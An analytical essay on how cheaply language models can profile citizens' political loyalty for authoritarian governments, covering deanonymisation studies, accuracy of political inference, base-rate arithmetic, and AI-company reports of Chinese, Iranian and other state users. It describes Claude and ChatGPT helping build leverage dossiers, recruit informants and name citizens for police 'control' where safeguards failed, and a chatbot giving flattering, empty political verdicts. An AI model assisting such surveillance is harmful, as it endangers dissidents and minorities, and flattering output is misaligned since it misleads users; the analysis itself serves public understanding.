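Officers may not check carefully. Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, expects Chinese police to have to confirm what AI agents propose, but thinks most officers would click "confirm" without much thought. If they spent 12 seconds on each person instead of two hours, checking would cost about $3,300. The government would then rely almost entirely on the model's judgement and have to accept its mistakes.

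### Putting names to anonymous accounts

The calculation assumes that the government already knows who wrote each text. Deanonymising an account used to take a skilled investigator. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this.

The researchers first tested an AI agent, a model that can search the web and choose its own next step. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked the agent to identify the user. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess in the remaining cases. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%.

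Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The agent took minutes to do work that Lermen and colleagues say could take a human investigator hours.

It did less well in other tests. It identified 13 of 25 academics who posted on the discussion site Reddit, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, with one wrong answer. The researchers also tried it on interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They ran the search on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it proposed names for 11. Nine appeared to be right, though the researchers had to judge this by hand.

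In a second experiment, the researchers started with a known person and looked for that person's anonymous account, as an official vetting the teacher would. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system summarised what each account revealed about its owner, shortlisted possible matches, and then picked one or none. The researchers set the confidence threshold for picking an account so that 90% of the picks would be right, and varied the number of candidates.

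| Accounts to choose from | Share of people correctly matched |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% |
| 10 million (extrapolated) | 36% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the share of people found by about nine percentage points. If the trend continues beyond the tested range, a system searching 10 million accounts would still find more than a third of the people it looked for. An older method that compared lists of employers, cities and skills found almost nobody at the same precision.

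These people were easier to find than most, since they had publicly linked their accounts to their real names and probably weren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that the share identified may be higher than it would be for other people, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same. That seems less certain for someone who deliberately posts false details.

Everyone in the main tests also had an account for the system to find, whereas plenty of real people have none. Let *a* be the share of searches for which a true match exists. Among those searches, the system gives the right answer at rate *t* and a wrong one at rate *e*. When there is no match, it still names somebody at rate *n*. Its precision is then

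*at* / (*at* + *ae* + (1 − *a*)*n*).

Suppose a system correctly identifies 60% of the people who have a match, names the wrong person for 6% of them, and names someone for 2% of the people who have no match. If everyone has a match, 91% of its answers are right. That falls to 71% if one person in ten has a match, and to 23% if one in a hundred does. The system can compensate by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues report that one version could still find about 9% of the people who had a match, with 90% of its answers correct, even when only one search in 10,000 had a match.

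The test was too small to confirm that last result. For 90% of the system's identifications to be correct at those odds, it could wrongly name someone in only about one in a million searches with no match. The researchers ran only 5,000 such searches.

People who write more are also easier to match. In another test, the researchers separated 9,781 Reddit users' posts in a large film forum from their posts in several smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. They also divided users' histories into earlier and later posts, with a year's gap between them, and matched about a third of people at 99% precision from among 10,000 candidates.

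Lermen and colleagues say the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would and mainly reduce the cost of finding them. A commenter on Schneier's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) suggested that this changes little for important targets, who already had to be careful, but a lot for people like the teacher.

Still, identifying an author costs much more than reading what the author wrote. At $1 to $4 each, identifying the people behind a million anonymous accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, compared with $6,000 for Luna to read a million files. An investigator who took four hours per account at $10 an hour would cost 10 to 40 times as much as the agent. Token prices have fallen since the study, but the agent also has to search the web, and OpenAI charges a cent per search on top of the tokens. Governments that can order a platform or phone company to reveal a user's name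 may not need the agent.

### Getting the text and joining it up

The estimate also leaves out the cost of obtaining the 50,000 tokens per person. Some governments would have to buy the data, intercept it or force companies to hand it over. Speech costs more to process than text because software has to transcribe it first. Paying agents to listen to every phone call in the teacher's town, 1.8 million hours a year, would cost roughly $90 million. Transcribing those calls would cost about $490,000 at OpenAI's cheapest listed price for its current transcription model, $0.27 an hour. Processing the transcripts with Luna would add around $2,200, if people speak about 9,000 words an hour.

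This is a very large saving, and nearly all of the remaining cost is transcription. The total doesn't include tapping the lines, and transcription may work badly for regional dialects or when several people talk at once.

Cheaper tokens don't help a government profile people who write very little. It would still need a neighbour, a broker or an informant to learn the politics of a farmer whose only recorded words are a few birthday greetings.

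Then someone has to join the records. The tax office may spell a name differently from the school register, and two women with the same name may live on the same street. If the government matched 1% of records to the wrong person, 100,000 people would have somebody else's words in their files, as many as the model flags in the example. Language models can help compare untidy records, but engineers still have to connect the databases and officials have to agree to share them. Fifty engineers and clerks at $10 an hour would cost $900,000 a year, or 15 times as much as having Luna read everything once.

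### The five steps then and now

A single ratio between human and machine costs would hide how differently the steps have changed.

| Step | Older methods | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | About one Stasi informant for every 85 East Germans | Little for text already on file, $0.27 an hour to transcribe calls, and informants where people leave no record |
| Tying | Clerks searching card indexes, or hours of detective work for an anonymous author | A database search for named records, or $1 to $4 per attempt for an anonymous account |
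| Judging | $20 a file, at two hours and $10 an hour | $0.006 to $0.48 a file |
| Deciding | Less than one clearance decision per officer per working day in Soviet Lithuania | Two hours for each flagged person, or seconds if officers approve whatever the model suggests |
| Carrying out | Long campaigns against Stasi targets, and up to five watchers per target in China at sensitive times | Much the same wherever people have to do the work |

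The cheaper language models have made the judging step of profiling hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. The saving on identifying anonymous authors is smaller and less reliable. Collecting information about people who put their lives online is nearly free, but collecting it about anyone else costs about as much as ever.

Acting on the list could easily cost more than everything else. If the government in the example assigned five people to watch each of the 100,000 flagged adults for ten working days, it would need about 22,000 staff-years, twice as many as people would have needed to read all 10 million files. If it only wanted to keep the flagged adults out of public jobs, it could just send the list to its personnel offices.

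## How accurately machines judge political loyalty

A language model can judge a person's file for less than a cent, but the judgement is only useful if it's right often enough. Researchers have tested this by giving models people's posts or survey answers and comparing the models' guesses with what those people said about their politics. The results ranged from worse than a crude statistical rule to right about four times in five.

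### Guessing politics from what people write

By 2023, models could infer other personal facts from posts. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 was the most accurate, inferring eight traits correctly 85% of the time at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). In one example, a user complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

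The 85% figure overstates the model's accuracy, though, because Staab and colleagues counted only the 1,066 traits, out of a possible 4,160, that human readers had already worked out with reasonable confidence. In the other cases, the comments presumably contained too little information. Politics also wasn't one of the eight types of trait.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether GPT-4o and a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1, could guess people's party from what they wrote online. They used 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They also used 2,000 Reddit users, whom they labelled by whether their comments were well received in a conservative forum or a Democratic one. They did not show the models anything these Reddit users had written in the two forums.

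A single text was rarely enough for GPT-4o to identify a user's party. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found, was 0.65 when it read one Debate.org argument and 0.62 when it read one user's comments in a single Reddit forum. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 because the two parties had roughly equal numbers of users.

Combining several texts by the same person improved the guesses. The researchers' best method had the model rate its confidence in each guess, then took a majority vote among the guesses with the highest rating. With this method, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on Reddit users' political comments and 0.80 on their other comments. The corresponding scores on Debate.org were 0.75 and 0.69.

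GPT-4o's ratings of its own confidence were surprisingly useful. It did no better than chance on the texts with the lowest confidence ratings, but scored above 0.8 on those with the highest. A government could therefore act only on high-confidence judgments, though this would leave more people unclassified.

On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed people's political leanings almost as well as arguments about politics (0.74), while arguments about sport, music, fashion and films revealed much less. GPT-4o was also more confident when a text mentioned Tesla, "boomers" or Taylor Swift, all of which have become political in the United States. The teacher's posts about hiking would probably reveal little, unless hiking has become political where she lives.

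On single texts, GPT-4o did only slightly better than older classifiers, the best of which scored 0.61 on Debate.org and 0.58 on Reddit. But unlike those classifiers, GPT-4o did not need examples from users whose party was already known. It also dates from 2024, so today's models may well do better.

Lee and colleagues chose people with clear party loyalties, which made the test easier than real profiling because the model only had to pick between two answers. A ruler's files would also include people who tolerate the government or never think about it, and these people could easily be the majority.

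The task is much easier when the text is openly political. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that the model Llama 3.3 correctly told left-wing from right-wing statements 98% of the time in one collection and 84.5% in another. These figures are for classifying statements, and a person may write one thing and vote for another. Guesses from indirect evidence are much less accurate. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model guessed people's party from the advertisements they had seen online. It was right 32% of the time from one browsing session, compared with 25% for human guessers, and 42% of the time from all of a person's sessions.

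A model may also have no evidence of a person's politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which people rated a chatbot's guesses about their politics. In one sample reply, the chatbot said the user had never mentioned politics. In another, it called the user's views "pragmatic and focused on evidence-based decision-making". That description would please almost anyone and gives an official no information, but it would look like a finding in a file.

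### Guessing politics from survey answers

A government that knows a few facts about someone might want to infer their political preferences. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained several models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and declared ideology. The best model was right 77% of the time, and three others were right about 70% of the time.

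*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which returns to these results, reports that in 21 of 24 comparisons the models beat a rule that assumed everyone prefers their own side's proposals. So the models picked up on views that cut across party lines. But the volunteers had told the models which side they were on, which is what a secret police officer would be trying to find out.

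Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a survey of Taiwanese voters. They gave three open-weight models a person's answers to 28 questions and five background facts, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer | 47% |
| Statistical model using background facts alone | 47% |
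| Best language model | 52% |
| Random forest trained on about 960 other respondents | 58% |

A random forest is an older statistical method that combines many simple decision trees. It had an advantage because it was trained on data from other Taiwanese respondents, but a government that runs surveys could train one the same way.

The language models were worst at guessing whether people wanted Taiwan to move towards independence or unification with China, which is also what Beijing would most want to know. On a scale from 0 to 10, they picked the right number 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But two of the three models' guesses were more spread out than the real answers, which doesn't look like hedging. Perhaps many people chose the middle of the scale and the models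 placed them nearer the ends.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly found that, in an American survey, the best of four language models only matched a simple lookup by demographic group, which was right 59% of the time. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the models were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup. In Rajasthan, too, a rule drawn from newspaper polls did as well as local leaders who knew the voters. A government with good survey data may not need a language model to guess how someone will answer a standard question. The models are more useful for analysing letters, posts and transcripts, which a lookup table can't process.

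Guesses about individuals can be poor even when the totals look good. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) described 3,880 Czech survey respondents to four models and asked how each had probably voted in 2021. The combined guesses came close to the official result, but the method relies on individual errors cancelling out, and some were large. The smallest model gave 61% of respondents no chance of having voted, although turnout was about 65%. The totals could help a party decide where to campaign, but the individual guesses are too unreliable for a personnel office to use in hiring.

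### Whom the models misjudge

Models predict some groups' political choices more accurately than others'. In Brazil, the models predicted the choices of liberals and graduates better than those of conservatives and people without degrees. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that a model predicted the votes of centre-left groups best and those of groups at the edges of the political spectrum worst.

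In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and asked which party each person should vote for. Gemini chose the party they had voted for just over a third of the time. It chose the far-right AfD for 29% of them, about twice the share who had voted for it, and the far-left Die Linke for fewer than 2%. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question was which party people should vote for, not which one they had chosen. But a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties, applied to the same answers, chose the AfD much less often and Die Linke more often.

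When Gemini's answer differed from the formula's, it was usually another party on the same side of politics. That might be good enough for a ruler who only wants to tell left from right, but it would be much less useful to a security service trying to tell a radical group from moderates on the same side.

Accuracy also varies by country and language. The best model in the Taiwanese test was Qwen, which has strong Chinese-language training. Google's Gemma, a model of the same size, did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models predicted national opinion better in richer countries with more internet users, though income and internet use each explained at most about a quarter of the variation. The places where parties rely most on handouts are often poor, with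 few internet users, so models may be least accurate there.

*Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025), a study of voting prediction, warns that minor changes in the wording of a request can significantly alter the results. A model could therefore rate the same teacher as loyal one day and doubtful the next because a clerk had rephrased the question.

### Looking for one person in ten thousand

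Whether any of these error rates is acceptable depends on how common the trait is. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. If it scanned a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 genuine threats, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Only about 1% of the people it flagged would be genuine threats.

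If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of opponents the system finds and *f* the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, its precision is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*, because there are far more non-opponents than opponents to misjudge. The table shows the results for other base rates and for accuracy closer to what the studies found, assuming that a system is equally accurate about opponents and everyone else.

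| Share who are opponents | Accuracy | People flagged per million | Flagged people who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 10,098 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 150,070 | 0.06% |
| 5% | 85% | 185,000 | 23% |
| 40% | 75% | 450,000 | 67% |
| 40% | 85% | 430,000 | 79% |

A list that is 99% wrong would be a terrible basis for arrests, but police could still use it to narrow a search. The system has cut a million people to about 10,000 and missed only one of the 100 opponents. If officers spent two hours on each name, the checks would take about 11 staff-years, which most police forces could manage. At 85% accuracy, the same checks would take 167 staff-years, and the system would already have missed 15 of the opponents. None of the studies that tested judgments of people's politics, rather than of single statements, found accuracy close to 99%.

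A second test can make the list much more accurate if its errors are independent of the first's. Another 99% accurate test, applied only to the 10,098 people on the list, would leave 98 of the opponents and about 100 of the innocent people, so roughly half of those left would be opponents. A third such test would raise that share to about 99%.

In practice, though, checks share errors. If the government has matched the teacher to somebody else's account, every model that reads her file will read the wrong person's posts. Two models may also misread the same joke because they were trained on much the same text, and an officer who has seen the first verdict may simply agree with it. Suppose a tenth of the innocent people on the list have files that would mislead any reader. The second check then leaves about 1,090 innocent people instead of 100, and only 8% of the people left on the list are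 opponents. If half of the innocent people have such files, that share falls to 2%.

A more independent check needs new information, such as an interview, a search or a report from someone who knows the suspect. People do most of that work, so having the machine read the file twice can't replace it.

### Sorting supporters from opponents

Profiling works much better for a party boss screening job applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for public jobs, 40% of them oppose the government, and the model is 85% accurate. It flags 430 people, of whom 340 are opponents, so its precision is 79%. It clears the other 570, of whom 510 are supporters.

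If the boss hires only people the model classifies as supporters, 89% of the jobs will go to actual supporters, compared with 60% if he hires at random. He will mistakenly turn away 90 supporters, most of whom will never learn why, but he may not care if he has more applicants than jobs.

The model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. When village brokers in Paraguay said which party someone supported, they were right about 80% of the time, and parties still paid them. At 75% accuracy, 82% of the people the model judged loyal would be supporters.

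This calculation needs applicants whose writing shows what they think, and a job applicant has every reason to make sure that it doesn't.

### What people hide

Most of these tests studied people who had little to fear from stating their politics. Where doing so is dangerous, people keep quiet, speak in code or express support they don't feel, which Kuran calls preference falsification. The teacher might delete her joke about a romantic evening by candlelight and post a photograph from the rally.

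When opponents hide their views, verdicts of loyalty lose more accuracy than verdicts of disloyalty. If half of the 400 opponents among the same 1,000 applicants write exactly like supporters, the model flags 170 open opponents, 30 hidden ones and 90 supporters, so 69% of the people it flags are still opponents. It also clears 200 opponents, up from 60, so only 72% of the people it clears are supporters, not much better than the 60% the boss would get by hiring at random.

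The government may not know that its system is missing opponents. American researchers could measure accuracy because people had told them which party they supported. A dictatorship has no such list of its hidden opponents, so it can't work out how many the system misses. It can get some idea of the total from opinion polls, which Farrell points out such governments quietly run for officials only. But a poll can show that 40% of a district is unhappy without identifying who they are, and people may lie to pollsters too.

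Coded speech is a different problem, because it does express an opinion, but only to those who understand the code. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes what happened after a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality", which never arrived. The censors had learned to catch that phrase, but people keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones. According to Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

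Officials also add errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. If the ministry judges headteachers by how many staff attend rallies, a headteacher may add the names of people who stayed at home. A model that uses the attendance list will count these false entries as evidence of loyalty.

### Models that learn from censored text

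Concealment can also distort the text that models learn from. Eddie Yang's experiment on Chinese social media posts found that repression made automated censorship less accurate. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with tools trained on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. These tools represent each word by numbers that reflect the words it tends to appear with. The two sets linked very different adjectives to ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action.

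Yang calls this loss of useful training data the "authoritarian data problem". Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data aren't enough to solve it. But *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, also by Yang, says that the existence of the free world can improve AI's ability to censor, as Twitter posts did in the experiment.

Law is more doubtful about foreign data, because people in China use slang and coded language that may not resemble what Chinese speakers write on X. Law therefore advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that the government can't collect examples of coded speech from them. Yang's results suggest that this advice could backfire, because plain criticism from abroad may give the government's models examples they lack.

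Today's language models are trained on a great deal of foreign text, but also on state propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that governments can shape models' output by controlling the media used to train them. The researchers expected the effect to be strongest in a state's main language, so they compared a model's answers to the same political question in different languages. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, even small changes to the training text produced systematically different answers.

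Nobody has shown how learning the official view affects a model's judgments of political loyalty. Such a model might rate mild criticism as extreme, or miss criticism that official sources never mention. Yang's experiment doesn't settle the question, because it tested whether a censorship model could spot sensitive posts, and a model can classify a post correctly but still misjudge the loyalty of the person who wrote it.

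### Whether better readers can see through concealment

Language models may detect political loyalties even when people try to hide them. A careful writer can avoid the word "corrupt" but still reveal their leanings through tone, interests or friends. This is plausible, and some evidence supports it.

When Lee and colleagues used a stricter filter to remove political material from people's non-political texts, the models still guessed people's political loyalty well. The models must have relied on how people used words, not just on how often each party used them, because "abortion" and "minimum wage" were among the most revealing terms even though Republicans and Democrats used them about equally often.

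Staab and colleagues came closer to testing concealment by running the Reddit comments through commercial software that removes names, places, ages and other identifying details. GPT-4's accuracy on the easiest cases fell from 85% to 44%, because many of those users had stated the fact outright. On the hardest cases it fell only from 69% to 62%. GPT-4 still named the right location 55% of the time after the software had deleted every place name it detected.

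Language models are also far better than older methods at linking accounts to people, mainly because they can reason about a shortlist of candidates. When Lermen and colleagues required 99% of their LinkedIn matches to be correct, their system found 45% of the people with this reasoning and 4.4% without it.

All of these tests used people who weren't trying to mislead anyone. Software that deletes a place name leaves other clues in the text, but a frightened person can add false ones, such as praise for the minister. A model can't easily tell sincere praise from fake praise if both use the same words. To measure how well a model does this, researchers would need people whose private views they knew and who had a strong reason to hide them in public.

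They also didn't test whether adding a person's contacts and movements to the text would expose hidden opponents. It probably would in some cases, since it's harder to stop seeing a friend than to avoid using a word. But the teacher's brother-in-law would count against her whether or not she agreed with him. The KGB in Lithuania made that sort of inference from card indexes.

### Whether a ruler minds the mistakes

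A ruler may care more about obedience than about knowing what people think. If the teacher hides her opinions, votes for the governing party and keeps her colleagues quiet, the government has most of what it wanted from her. The system's failure to find out what she thinks may not harm the ruler for years.

Low precision doesn't stop a threat from working, either. In the simple model of vote buying, compliance depended on the gap between the chance of being caught for disloyalty and the chance of being falsely accused. A system that flags 99% of people who break the rules and 1% of those who obey them has a gap of 98 percentage points, so obeying is clearly safer, even if rule-breakers are so rare that 99% of the people it flags are innocent.

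Citizens can't see the 990,000 or so people the system correctly left alone, but they may hear that the police have arrested a neighbour who did nothing. If nearly everyone arrested is innocent, obedience can look pointless even when it is the safer choice. A ruler therefore has a reason to hide the system's mistakes, which is easier with a rejected job application than with an arrest.

Accurate information about loyalty matters more in a crisis. Farrell cites East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring, where people were much angrier than they had dared to say and a small incident could set off mass protests. A model that mistakes silence for support would miss this anger until the protests began. A commenter on Farrell's essay replied that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good information about public opinion. Both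 could be right, since a government can be badly informed for decades before a crisis in which that does it serious harm.

How much error a ruler can tolerate also depends on the job. In the example with hidden opponents, 28% of the people the model cleared actually opposed the government. A ruler could tolerate that among deputy heads of provincial schools, but not among his bodyguards.

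## Governments and parties that already profile people with language models

Most public evidence of governments profiling people with language models comes from the companies that sell the models. These companies look for and ban customers who break their rules, and they publish some of the cases. The main set of cases is in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which includes surveillance operations that the company shut down between January and July.

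These cases show that such profiling happens, but not how often. An AI company sees only its own users, so it would miss a security service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it usually couldn't see what users did with the answers. News stories such as Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeat Anthropic's account without independently confirming it. Claude and ChatGPT refused some of the most explicit requests in these cases, but safeguards failed on others, and users got much of the help they wanted.

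The table shows which of the five steps Claude helped with in Anthropic's main profiling cases, and whose work it replaced.

| User | Steps Claude helped with | Staff it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious-affairs office | Judging | One team of analysts or several |
| Chinese city police and state security | Collecting, judging and some deciding | Not stated |
| Chinese contractor targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Tying, judging and some carrying out | Interpreters and specialists, number not stated |
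| Iranian security units | Collecting, tying and judging, partly by writing software | Engineers and analysts, number not stated |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Collecting and tying, by writing software | Engineers, number not stated |
| Surveillance vendor in the Gulf market | Judging | Not stated |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Judging, mainly of constituencies | Not stated |

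### One office instead of many analysts

The Chinese religious-affairs case is the clearest example of a model replacing people who read files. The users had Claude write dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Each dossier followed a template, with headings for the person's dealings with China, any scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning anything officials could use as leverage. Claude filled in the template by translating and summarising sources in several languages.

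Anthropic gives two versions of how much labour this saved. In its summary of trends, it says that a unit that once had many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month. Axios repeated this version. In its description of the case, Anthropic says only that one operator did the work of a team, which could be true of an office that never had a team to replace.

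If "thousands" means 2,000 a month and an analyst would need two hours for each investigation, the office would be doing the work of about 27 full-time analysts, which fits the first version reasonably well. But a single operator handling all 2,000 investigations would have four and a half minutes for each, far too little to check a dossier against its sources.

It isn't clear what officials did with the dossiers or how good they were. The case is also better evidence about finding leverage over people than about judging their loyalty, because a cardinal's loyalties are publicly known. But the targets also included private citizens, such as an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

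A second Chinese operation, probably a contractor working for government clients, may have saved the work of only one or two clerks by using Claude. It had Claude score 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for political sensitivity and turn them into briefings for officials. A fast reader would need about 80 minutes to read thirty articles of 800 words each, and writing the briefings would have taken longer.

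### Ten people to "control"

Anthropic also banned three accounts that it linked to city police and state security in China. All three were used for "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

A cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public sentiment online, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The bureau also wanted details of overseas events, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Such information could help someone carry out an operation, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone did.

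The third user, whom Anthropic describes as a police academy student in one place and a police academic in another, got Claude to write guidance naming ten private citizens for "control". The guidance grouped them by what the police should do, such as stopping them from delivering a petition, summoning them for a coercive talk or watching their movements and messages. Claude therefore at least drafted decisions about how the police should treat these people, as well as judgements about them.

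An experienced officer could have sorted ten people in a morning, so using a language model saved very little time. If the police then assigned five watchers to each person, as Pei says some local authorities do at sensitive times, acting on the list would have taken 50 people. The list might also have been a student exercise that no police force ever used.

### Recruiting informants in a language the recruiter didn't speak

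In the Syrian operation, Claude helped with recruiting informants inside a wary group, which the Stasi had found particularly hard. The user had already extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude matched people's identities across platforms and profiled those who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The user also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, where the Chinese authorities could threaten them.

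The user, who spoke no Arabic, offered people money to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and advised the user on how to continue. Previously this would have taken an interpreter and probably someone who knew the region well.

Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone accepted. It thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. Even so, the case suggests that models can help recruit the informants still needed to attend private meetings, as well as help after those informants have delivered their reports.

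### Chinese police and their own models

Chinese police can use domestic models instead of relying on American companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. According to the user, teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. The reports also referred to AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. The user mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, and OpenAI learned about the profiling only through these reports.

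The operations still needed many people. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on them in that province and mentioned similar teams elsewhere. If all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level regions had a team that size, the total would be 9,300. OpenAI could not confirm the user's figures and says only that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff.

This is one of the few cases with any evidence of what happened to the targets. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China over a suspected pro-Taiwan post. Other updates described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, much as the Stasi did in its *Zersetzung* campaigns. OpenAI couldn't check what happened offline, but it found, as the user had claimed, that X had restricted one dissident's account and that impostors were using the dissident's name and picture.

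The user also claimed that harassment had made some critics post less or give up, but three of the targeted accounts that OpenAI checked were still active in November 2025. Much of the propaganda also seems to have failed. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and by the user's own count, fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments.

OpenAI's other cases mostly involve plans. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), a user probably connected to a Chinese government body wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs travelled. Another user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT found only public information, without the organisers' names. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts that asked for a concept for a system to monitor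 "key persons" on social media and received general advice about storing data. None of these cases shows a working system or any saving in staff.

In 2025, OpenAI said its evidence was consistent with individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it on a large scale. A year later, Anthropic found a state security bureau writing a manual. Chinese agencies may have become more organised since then, or the two companies may have caught different users.

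The blogger netaskari writes in *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters* that Chinese security agencies had long collected far more data than they could process. This supports the view that a shortage of people to read the data limited their surveillance, although the police were already trying to solve this problem with ordinary data analysis in 2017.

It is harder to tell how much of the backlog language models now process. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, says the Chinese Communist Party uses them to automate censorship and enhance surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* makes the more cautious claim that police are exploring DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing.

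Other evidence comes from companies promoting their products and from patents. In The New York Times' *China’s security state sells an AI dream*, a representative of the speech recognition company iFlytek says its software can help police infer when a caller is talking indirectly about a crime. The company also claims to support 202 Chinese dialects, which would remove one obstacle to transcribing calls cheaply. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals to use AI to predict unrest from camera footage, social media posts and reports from social services. One patent came from a police academy, but a patent doesn't show that anyone built the system. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) also covers Chinese companies' tools for profiling individuals and predicting their behaviour, though some of these tools may not use language models.

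Officers in Chinese command centres used to coordinate police units using data that AI had sifted. Weber says language models are now taking over that coordination. If so, the models are starting to help carry out decisions, though mainly by directing police to locations. Weber still expects the party to remain vulnerable to people's inventiveness and unpredictability.

Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, calls the use of AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy below him is still fragmented. AI platforms are supposed to give the central leadership a better view of events, but they may do that without making rival agencies cooperate or saving them much work.

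Minority languages are another weak point. China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires local governments to strengthen early warning of ethnic tensions. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, report that commercial models would still write hate speech in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. They conclude that AI can't yet meet the law's demands for policing. But they tested what the models would write for a user, and a police system might still recognise the same words in a post. They also found that the state had made progress on minority-language data, but that this had not reached the commercial models.

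### Iran's shared files

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units fed information into a case-management system called Arman. Each file listed a person's national ID number, social media accounts, criminal record and beliefs, and had a tab marked "action", presumably for what officials had decided to do.

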